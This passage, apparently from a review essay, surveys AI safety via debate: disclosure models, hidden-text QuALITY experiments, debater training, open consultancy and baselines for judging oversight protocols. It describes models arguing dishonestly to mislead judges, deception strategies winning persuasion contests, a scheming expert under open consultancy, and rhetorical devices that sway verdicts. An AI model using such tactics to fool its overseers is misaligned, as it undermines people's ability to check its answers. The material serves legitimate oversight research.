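Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, analyse a more symmetrical case, in which an agent and a challenger each have some chance of holding evidence, and each shows it only if it moves an observer's belief the way they want. In the H example, if H is true, there is also a document that proves it, and the supporter of H holds that document with probability p. If both sides are silent, the probability of H is (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − q)).

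| Supporter's chance of holding proof if H is true (p) | Opponent's chance of holding proof if H is false (q) | Belief in H after silence from both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The same silence can therefore make H very likely, very unlikely or neither, depending on what each debater had access to, which the judge can't learn from the transcript. A judge who thinks the opponent's chance is 0.9 when it is 0.2 will be far too confident in H. Whoever runs the debate can help by recording which files each debater could open and which searches it made.

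Unequal access to evidence can also distort what people do before any debate begins. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' main example, an agent chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. The agent cares only about what an observer believes the project is worth. The observer doesn't see the choice, and the agent gets proof of the outcome with probability q. If the observer expects the safe project, the agent does better with the risky one, averaging 4 + q instead of 4, because it can reveal a 6 and hide a 0. When only a hostile challenger has evidence, the agent becomes too cautious. They find that the agent chooses the best project only when both sides are equally likely to have evidence. An AI agent that picks its own experiments and then defends the results in a debate would face similar incentives, which is a reason to give its opponent the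 same access to the logs.

All these calculations assume that the judge can verify the document. If the opponent could forge a convincing one, it would produce a damning document whether or not H was true, so seeing it would leave the judge's belief in H at 0.5.

### When there is room for only part of the evidence

Disclosing a fact in a debate always uses up some of the debater's word limit and the judge's patience. Even a small burden like this stops the unraveling early. In the grades example, suppose it costs a seller 60p to show a certificate. A seller with grade 2 would gain only 50p by being told apart from a seller with grade 1, so both stay silent and the buyer can't tell which is which. Similarly, a debater could leave out a minor but relevant document if quoting it would use up words needed for something else.

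A limit on how much evidence the judge can take in also changes which evidence the parties present. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only k of the salesman's N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't misled, but doesn't learn how bad the others are.

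When a party can prove only some of the facts, a rule about which to show first can help the judge learn more. Lipman describes a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a product has several attributes, each high or low, and the seller has time to prove only one. If sellers pick one of their high attributes at random, the buyer learns only that at least one is high. If they show the first high attribute on a fixed list, a seller who shows the fourth has revealed that the first three are low. A judge could apply the same rule by asking each debater for the earliest passage in a document that supports its case. This works only if the debater follows the rule or the opponent can point out an earlier passage.

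In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) ask what an opponent adds when the judge can hear only two arguments in total. Five facts each favour one of two answers, and the right answer is the one that most of the facts favour. Both debaters know all five. To make an argument, a debater shows the judge one fact that favours their own side, and neither debater can lie. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that give the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

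| Procedure | Fewest wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One debater gives an argument and the other answers it | 3 |

The best rule for a single speaker requires two favourable facts from the first three, or both of the last two. A speaker with three or more favourable facts can always meet this. A speaker with exactly two can meet it in four cases, and these are the rule's four mistakes. If the judge instead accepted any two favourable facts, the judge would make ten mistakes.

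So adding an opponent makes the outcome slightly worse if the debaters speak simultaneously, and slightly better if the second can reply to the first. The improvement also depends on the judge applying a seemingly arbitrary rule. If the first debater shows fact 1, the second can win only by replying with fact 2, and if the first shows fact 3, the second can win only by replying with fact 4. A judge who simply weighed the evidence would see no reason for this rule, because the facts are independent and equally important. It works because a debater with more facts available is more likely to have the particular one required.

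People may have some intuition for rules like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer an expert's report that one television channel was better on Tuesday. About 69% thought a report favouring the other channel on Wednesday would be a better reply than one about Thursday, although both reports would be equally informative.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, extend the idea and connect it with AI debate. In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have tended to help productivity. Of 40 rises, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. Each economist submits four examples, and the politician has time to check only those eight. Both can easily find four, so the examples alone don't show which economist has more. But if the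 politician announces an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with more examples to choose from is likely to satisfy it better.

In one version, the politician ranks all possible submissions at random and declares in advance that the higher-ranked one wins. One economist can form 35,960 different sets of four examples and the other only 70, so the economist with less evidence wins about once in 500 debates. If each submitted a single example instead, that economist would win one time in five. Heckett and Conitzer show that the error can fall even faster if the debaters know what evidence the other has. The side with more evidence usually wins, so the scheme helps only when that side is right. It would not help where one damning document outweighs everything else, and a human judge could hardly rank every possible submission.

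If the judge can look something up, even a single biased speaker can help by showing where to look. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes a worker who claims to have done well in two previous jobs, and an employer who has time to call only one of the former employers. Suppose the worker's score in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire if the two scores total at least 1. An employer who always calls about the first job makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. An employer who lets the worker choose the job, and hires only if the score there is at least 2/3, is wrong a sixth of the time.

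Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that, with two facts and one check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. One option is to refuse everyone, which is wrong only when the request is justified. Another is to ask for both facts and check one at random. An honest speaker with a justified request always passes, and a speaker with an unjustified request must lie about at least one fact, so the check catches the lie at least half the time. If the request is justified with probability d, the two options are wrong with probability d and at most (1 − d)/2, and the smaller of these is never more than 1/3. The speaker has no opponent here, and the guarantee comes from a check that the speaker doesn't control.

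### Judges who make too little of silence

The theory so far assumes that the judge knows how to interpret silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with people playing a simple disclosure game, in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Senders were accurate on average about how receivers would act, and those who withheld more did so largely in line with their beliefs about receivers. An earlier version of the paper found that senders disclosed less often than the equilibrium predicts, and offered the receivers' mistake as the reason businesses volunteer so little about the quality of their products.

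A judge who makes this mistake lets a lone advocate stay silent without penalty. In the H example, suppose the supporter has no opponent and would have proof nine times in ten if H were true. If the supporter produces nothing, the judge should lower the probability of H to 0.09, but a judge who ignores the silence leaves it at 0.5. An opponent with access to the evidence helps this judge by producing a document that counts strongly against H, so the judge doesn't have to infer anything from silence. But if the opponent is silent too, the judge must still interpret silence, which requires knowing how likely the opponent was to have anything.

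Feedback matters for AI debate. Experimenters can tell judges after each debate whether they were right, but judges will get little or no feedback on questions whose answers are unknown. Judges could first practise on questions with known answers, although what they learn there about interpreting a debater's silence would mislead them if the debaters on the real questions had different access to the facts.

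Telling judges to assume the worst doesn't always help, because sometimes there is no single worst case. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) describe a centrist incumbent who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country better. Each is equally likely. The voter's payoff is 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent. If the incumbent says nothing, the voter has only an even chance of picking the better challenger, and so re-elects the incumbent. In another equilibrium, the voter treats silence as strong evidence for one particular challenger, and the incumbent loses. Gieczewski and Titova consider this inference implausible, because the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet whichever challenger is better. Similarly, a judge may be sure that a debater is hiding something without knowing which answer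 the hidden fact supports.

### Two copies of one model

Debates often use two copies of the same model, as in the self-play that Irving and colleagues proposed. Even with directly opposed goals, the copies can miss the same facts. They learned from the same text up to the same date, so if that text contained a false report and no correction, both may treat the report as true. Given the same search tool, they may enter similar queries, open the same pages, and misread a table in the same way. A debater rewarded for winning still can't reveal a document it never found or correct an error it shares with its opponent.

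The earlier example, in which a damning document exists only if H is false, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model searches for the document, finds nothing and answers H. If the model finds the document 70% of the time when it exists, the probability of H is now 1 / (2 − 0.7), or 0.77. A second copy, arguing against H, then runs its own search and also produces nothing. If the copies' failures were independent, both would miss an existing document only 9% of the time, and the probability of H would rise to 0.92. If the second copy always misses what the first one missed, its failed search adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.77.

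Real copies probably fall in between. In the basketball study by Reber and colleagues, forecasts from one small model often picked different winners for the same game, so copies of a model don't always make the same mistakes. But copies can disagree often and still have the same gaps in their knowledge, because random variation in a model's output doesn't give it facts it never learned.

An experimenter can measure the overlap in what two debaters miss by planting documents in a large collection and having both search it. If each copy misses 30% of the planted documents and the misses are independent, the two should miss about 9% in common. If they miss 25% in common, the judge should give the second copy's silence very little weight. The same test would show whether replacing one copy with a different developer's model helps. It may not help much, because models from different developers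 can share training text and search engines.

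## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

In the best-known debate experiments, both debaters get the full text of a short story, while the judge gets only a question about it and two possible answers. Most of the questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Researchers usually take them from its hard subset, where most annotators who had 45 seconds with the story chose a wrong answer and every annotator with unlimited time chose the right one. The judge could therefore usually answer correctly after reading the story, but has to rely instead on what the debaters say and quote.

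Michael and colleagues report that in two earlier experiments on QuALITY, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the story and one or two turns of argument, and that the arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. The judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters' snippets. Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and let each debate run until the judge was ready to decide.

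### People as debaters

Nineteen people acted as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The source texts were science fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. A lone consultant got twice that allowance, so that a round contained the same amount of text in both formats.

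Judges stated a probability for each answer before the first round and after every later one. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p was the final probability they assigned to the correct answer and t was the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who said 50–50 and asked for no more rounds would score −1.

| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Judge's average score |
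|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

When the experts were people, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Judges had almost no other information about the answer, since they started with probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest accuracy anyone could expect was about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or arguable.

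Judges also needed less of the story in debate than in consultancy. The average debate revealed 3.5% of it, and the average consultancy revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the opponent. If an opponent who has read the story leaves a claim unchallenged, the judge can believe it without a quote, whereas a lone consultant has to support every claim with quotes. This is some of the better evidence that an opponent contributes more than extra quotations. But the length of the quotes doesn't measure their relevance, and the quotes in a debate came from both sides, so the judge may have seen a better selection.

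The scores are weaker than the accuracies. Only human debate scored above the −1 that a judge could get by declining to judge. The penalty for extra rounds partly explains the low scores, but judges were also overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the group of debaters changed and the conditions started at different times. Debates ran from February to August 2023, but the researchers added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July.

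### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, often more than one per verdict. Their accuracy figures imply 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy, so each verdict accounts for about four percentage points.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
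| Honest side didn't present important evidence when it was needed | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest side didn't respond to the other side | 0% | 21% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| Question was faulty or its official answer wrong | 4% | 13% |
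| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 8% | 13% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 4% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Honest side said something false and the judge found out | 4% | 8% |
| Question turned on a slight difference in meaning | 0% | 8% |
| Correct answer needed a large inference beyond the text | 8% | 4% |
| Session was hard to follow | 4% | 4% |

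In 13 of the 25 failed consultancies, a dishonest consultant kept the decisive evidence from the judge. An opponent with access to the same story can show the judge that evidence, which is the benefit the disclosure models predict. But those models assume that a party will show any evidence that helps its case. In 11 of the 24 failed debates, the honest debater had access to the whole story and wanted to win, yet didn't use an important passage or argument when it was needed.

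Michael and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging because a more skilled debater would miss less, though they add that the dishonest debater would improve too. Better evidence wouldn't have prevented some of the other errors, such as those that occur when a judge stops after one round and never hears the reply to a lie. The researchers suggest requiring another round.

### GPT-4 as the debater

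When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans. Judges complained that they couldn't reliably get new quotes from it.

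GPT-4 was also a poor liar, which made consultancy look better. Judges were correct 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. The researchers suspect that judges could tell which answer to reject when they caught the model in a clumsy lie, but had no such signal when it was honest. A consultant this bad at deceiving people leaves an opponent little to correct. The researchers also acknowledge that a better prompt might have made the model more skilled.

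The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with model debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and could contain at most 900 words. The judges were models or people. In the human test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

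| Judge | No story and no help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with all of it. Debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400 questions. The human figures are harder to compare across the row because nobody could judge the same question twice. The human figure of 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, and the 89% comes from QuALITY's original annotators.

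In half of the protocols, the human judge could ask the debaters questions between rounds. This made no difference to accuracy in debate, which surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who lacks a particular fact should benefit from asking for it.

### What persuasiveness did to accuracy

To test whether debaters who get better at persuading also get better at deceiving, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of different strengths from four models. They varied how many versions of each argument a debater could choose from, and whether it revised its arguments after criticism. The debaters then played a tournament that gave each an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. The rating depends only on how often a debater persuades the judge, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

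Each debater next argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The higher its rating, the more often the judge chose the correct answer. Greater persuasiveness helped both sides but helped the honest side more. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

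The quotes may partly explain the result in debate. Within each model family, the stronger debaters used more verified quotes, and the strongest model, GPT-4-Turbo, invented fewer quotes. If the judge rewards genuine quotes, and the story contains more of them that support the true answer, then a debater that learns to persuade is partly learning to supply evidence. The gain was less clear when a different model picked the arguments, so it also depended on fitting the arguments to the particular judge.

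Khan and colleagues then tested quotes and arguments separately. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, accuracy was highest when the debaters could give only quotes, lower when they could give both quotes and arguments, and lowest when they could give only arguments. For this judge, adding free-form arguments to the quotes therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Human judges also seem to have relied on quotes. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the preparatory rounds, 81% said they mostly used quotes to decide.

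Human judges got 12% of debates wrong, and in 67% of those the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly. Often the debater never used a passage in the story that plainly proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent. In 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, quotes could hardly have demonstrated the correct answer. Judges got 22% of consultancies wrong, and in 74% of those they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

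### Training models to win

Picking the best of 16 arguments is an easier substitute for training. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an attempt to train versions of Claude 2 to debate. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. Reinforcement learning rewarded the speech that the judge preferred. The judge trained at the same time, on questions with known answers.

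On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 77.7% after 50 steps. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions but without the speeches, stayed at about 67%, so debate added about six points at the start and almost eleven at the end. The blind judge's accuracy was far above the 48% that Khan and colleagues measured without a story, which left the speeches less room to raise accuracy. These accuracies are averages over debaters of every strength, so the improvement reflects the judge's training. Using stronger debaters did not greatly affect accuracy.

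Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find such an effect. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They trained it on transcripts of earlier debates and then had it debate itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played the debate out from each. They scored each speech by the judge's average confidence at the end, and trained the model to make the higher-scoring speech more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

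On 433 test questions, the judge was four points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the model they started from. Training a consultant in the same way did not improve the judge's accuracy. The fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the initial model. The trained consultants quoted 70% less, a barely significant fall, and filled their second speech almost entirely with quotes from the first.

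Arnesen and colleagues also tested two formats that fall between consultancy and debate, to find out what the second debater contributed. In the first, the judge assessed two consultancies separately, one for each answer, and the researchers averaged the results. In the second, the judge read both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant had seen the other's.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
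|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The judge's accuracy was nine points higher with debate than with one consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing a case for each answer. At most two came from letting the debaters reply to each other, and even those may reflect differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round debates. Either these small models were poor at refuting each other or the judge took little notice of their refutations.

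In one sample debate, the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a character's plan to have children and build up a community. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather's remark about a fortune of a hundred million dollars. Both quotes are genuine. The judge sees the best passage each side could find and has to decide which one answers the question.

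### Giving the judge the article

Kenton and colleagues compared judges who could not see the source text with judges who could, using 128 questions from each of three datasets. Besides QuALITY, they used BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a version of GPQA in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

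Every judge did best when it read the article. Debate came second, ahead of consultancy and of answering without the article, except that the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate between two stronger models than with no help. It is probably better to give the judge the document when possible, and to use hidden-text debate only for sources the judge can't obtain or doesn't have time to read.

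The three tasks differ in how much the hidden text matters. Kenton and colleagues point out that judges may already know the facts behind a BoolQ question. With a science-fiction story, judges depend on the debaters for the facts. In the GPQA version, the dishonest debater had to find support for a wrong answer in a text written to explain the right one. This gave the honest debater a large advantage, so the GPQA version is an easy test of whether debate leads judges to the right answer.

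Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds with model judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges can often settle QuALITY questions after the opening statements. If so, these debates hardly test whether debaters can expose flaws in each other's answers.

In another experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden text. Judges mostly believed it in open consultancy, where it argued alone, so they did better than in open debate, where a second model argued for the other answer. But when the AI had chosen wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. An opponent helps more when the first model is less reliable, and this one made few errors for an opponent to catch.

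### Hidden-text debates in 2025 and 2026

The debaters in these studies were models from 2023 and 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. A current model would probably not repeat a third of its quotes, as GPT-4 did, and would probably lie more skilfully as a consultant. Researchers have since used hidden texts to study narrower questions than whether debate works better than consultancy.

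*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also examines the effect of persuasiveness. The researchers wrote 35 short instructions for debaters, grouped into families such as logic, flattery and deception, and had debaters following them compete on QuALITY questions. After each of 20 generations, they discarded the worse half of most families and had a model write variations on the rest. The debaters and judges were all Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Instructions that won more debates also led the judge to the right answer more often on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89.

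That figure comes from the smallest model and a run with only ten questions. It also includes a family of strategies that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which probably strengthens the correlation. In the last two generations of another run, deception overtook logic as the most successful family. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) covers debates modelled on those of Kenton and colleagues, with judges and debaters of varying capability. Results on BoolQ mostly stayed flat as judge or debater capability changed, unlike those on QuALITY. One would expect this if judges needed less help from the debaters on BoolQ.

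*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment and the result least favourable to debate. The experiment used four detective mysteries instead of science fiction. Each of 369 people read one six-speech debate without having read the story. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent character whom many readers of the full story had suspected. The researchers told both models not to invent facts.

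In most of the debates, one side also used extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to cling to the first thing they hear. On average, these rhetorical devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. No single device had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues had kept only speeches that swayed at least one of six model judges, so an ordinary jargon-filled speech might have less effect. But training a debater to win would select for persuasive speeches in much the same way.

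Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second. The speaking order was fixed for each story, so these figures come from different pairs of stories, and some of the difference may be due to the stories themselves. With roughly equal numbers of judges for each story, the figures imply an overall accuracy of about 52%, barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged without a debate, so their results can't show whether the debates helped.

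This is far below the 88% that human judges reached in Khan and colleagues' study, but the judges here had a different task. The researchers chose mysteries because their evidence allows competing interpretations, so a judge who had read the whole story would still have had to work out who did it. The judges also had one practice round, whereas Khan and colleagues had trained and selected theirs.

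Among the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Focusing on physical evidence may have made them more accurate, or physical evidence may have been more prominent in the easier debates.

### What a hidden story guarantees

A QuALITY story is short enough for both debaters to read in full, so an opponent's silence is informative. When the evidence is spread over thousands of papers, silence may mean only that neither debater opened the relevant one. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would extend to such large bodies of evidence.

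The story is also the final authority on its own events. Characters can lie, but no document outside the story can show that the story is wrong. By contrast, a verified quote from a laboratory report proves only that the report contains those words, because the instrument may have been faulty or somebody may have forged the report. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that even with fiction, debate would fail without verified quotes, because a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

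Finally, people had checked that the story contained the answer. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, and one of the two options was always right. With a real question, the available documents may not settle the answer, or both debaters may be wrong. The debaters may also know things they can't quote. Michael and colleagues give the example of an expert's intuition, which draws on too many cases to convey in a short passage.

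## Separating the value of argument from the value of evidence

A debate gives a judge who can't read the story both passages from it and arguments about what those passages mean. The hidden-text experiments show that the two together help. Finding out how much the arguments help requires comparing this judge with one who gets only the passages, and the usual baselines don't include that comparison.

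### What the usual baselines compare

The most obvious baseline, the judge's accuracy with no help, can mislead when the source text is hidden. A judge reading a debate then sees more than a judge working alone, so higher accuracy with debate may show only that some evidence is better than none. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. Carro and colleagues ask judges for an answer before the debate, which shows whether they already knew it but not which part of the debate changed their minds.

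In random consultancy, the judge sees evidence, but half the time an advocate of the wrong answer chooses it. In debate, the judge always hears from an advocate of the right answer as well. Debate's advantage over random consultancy therefore includes a benefit that the judge could get by reading a separate statement from each side, without the two sides responding to each other.

A judge could also believe whatever answer an AI gives. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so a judge who always believed it would be right equally often. That is more accurate than judges are in many debates, although nobody would be supervising the AI.

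### Scoring the incentive to be honest

Their solution is to measure how much an agent gains by telling the truth, instead of how often the judge is right. They run each protocol twice on every question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to the true answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge then gives to the false one. The agent score difference is

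log p(true) − log p(false).

In their example, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent is truthful and 0.6 when it is lying, a difference of log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. If this judge had to pick an answer each time, it would side with the agent in both runs and be right only half the time. But the agent would still do better by being honest, and that incentive is what matters if the judge's belief is the agent's training reward.

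The measure also makes the unaided judge a fair baseline. An agent rewarded for agreeing with this judge does best by giving the answer the judge already favours, so the score is how strongly the judge leans towards the truth. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever debater is being scored, and the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge.

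Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors and avoid infinite values. In their version, scores range from −2 (worst) to 2 (best).

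| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate beats consultancy by a large margin but beats the judge working alone by only a small one. When the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to 1, the score is 4p − 2, where p is the probability given to the right answer. Converted from average scores, that probability was about 81% when the judge worked alone and about 85% after a simultaneous debate. The comparison with consultancy, taken alone, would make debate seem far more helpful than this.

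The experiment is small. It used one judge model, which was weak even at the time, and the honest and dishonest agents were only following prompts. The scores in the table also combine agents with and without the calculator, so they don't show how much the calculator helped. It may not have helped much, because the wrong answers mostly contained conceptual mistakes, such as confusing "more" with "less", rather than arithmetic errors.

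The agent score difference can be used to compare protocols, but it doesn't separate the value of evidence from the value of argument, because a decisive quote raises the difference in the same way as a decisive argument.

### Letting the consultant choose a side

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposes a stronger baseline to compare debate against. An AI expert picks an answer and justifies it, and is rewarded in training for how convincing a non-expert judge finds the justification. After training, users adopt the answer the expert picks. Roger argues that this can work even if the expert is scheming, because when the truth is easier to argue for, an expert trained to convince will argue for the truth.

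Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue, can beat debate if the judge is erratic. Suppose the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but how convincing each justification is varies widely at random. A debate judge compares two such justifications and is right little more than half the time. The open consultant can't predict how convincing a particular justification will be, so it does best by always choosing the side with the higher average, which is the true one.

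In another of Roger's examples, an expert has to support an answer with quotes from a large collection of texts, and the judge can read only Spanish. A Spanish quote that supports the true answer convinces the judge completely, and a quote in any other language leaves the judge at 50–50. Few of the quotes are in Spanish, so debate leads the judge to the true answer only slightly more than half the time. But an open consultant who doesn't know which language the judge reads will always defend the true answer in case the judge can read the quote, including on questions where the judge can't.

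This reasoning depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood when no opponent replies. A commenter on the post objected that a non-expert who hears only one side might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational or that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge can compare the two arguments. Roger concedes that if both sides are equally convincing, a scheming open consultant can be wrong every time, whereas one assigned a side at random leaves the judge right half the time.

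Another commenter, who had worked on the consultancy experiments, explained that random assignment starts every method from the same 50–50 position, which makes it easier to see how much information each one adds. It was never meant as a practical way to get answers. If the AI is already right 90% of the time, differences between methods are hard to see. So random consultancy is reasonable for measuring information, and open consultancy is the better comparison for someone deciding what to use. When the judge can't see the text, both kinds of consultancy still deliver evidence and argument together.

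### A test with four arms

A simple way to separate the value of argument from the value of evidence is to give the same questions to four groups of judges. The figures here are invented to show the calculation.

| Arm | What the judge sees | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The question and two answers | 50% |
| Quotes only | The quotes that both debaters chose, without their arguments | 68% |
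| Debate | The same quotes with the arguments | 78% |
| Full evidence | The whole source, without any arguments | 92% |

Seeing the whole source adds 42 points to the judge's score (92 − 50). Debate recovers 28 of them, or two thirds, but 18 of those come from the quotes alone, and the arguments add only 10. The judge loses the remaining 14 points by relying on the debaters instead of reading the source.

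If the full-evidence arm had instead scored 60%, most of the judges' difficulty would have been in reasoning about the source. Judges could then score higher with debate than with full evidence, which would strongly support the value of argument.

The 10 points depend on keeping the quotes the same in both arms. Debaters who know they can only quote will choose different passages from those who can explain what a passage means. Judges in the quotes-only arm should therefore see the quotes from the actual debates with everything else removed. A version in which the debaters prepare quotes to stand alone is also worth running.

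The 18 points also include the effect of the debaters' skill at finding passages. An extra arm could show judges the same amount of text picked by an ordinary search tool. If judges in that arm scored 60%, the debaters' choice of quotes would account for 8 of the 18 points. Small samples would make estimates of all these differences imprecise. With 200 independent verdicts per arm, the 10-point effect of argument would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 4.

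Khan and colleagues came close to testing the value of argument separately from that of evidence. Adding arguments to quotes made their model judge less accurate, but they kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues take the result to mean that verified quotes contributed more than argument did, and they doubt that people overseeing superhuman AI will have a tool for verifying quotes.

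Selecting good evidence doesn't always require an opponent either. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) updates the 2018 pixel game. Nobody makes arguments, and the judge sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. On handwritten digits, a judge seeing random cells was right 60.6% of the time. When both protocols could search equally hard for good cells, judges trained on each protocol's selections reached at most 92.3% accuracy with debate and 95.8% with a single consultant choosing every cell. But when the judge had been trained only on random cells, accuracy fell as the consultant searched harder, while it held steady in debate. The opponent helped mainly when the judge hadn't been trained on the other side's way of selecting evidence.

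Another way to isolate part of the argument is to remove only the replies. Arnesen and colleagues did this by having their judge read two consultants' cases together. On questions they classed as easy, the judge was right 82.2% of the time with the separate cases and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, the figures were 62.0% and 65.7%. Replies may therefore matter more on hard questions, although even there the difference is under four points.

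### Judges with limited time to read

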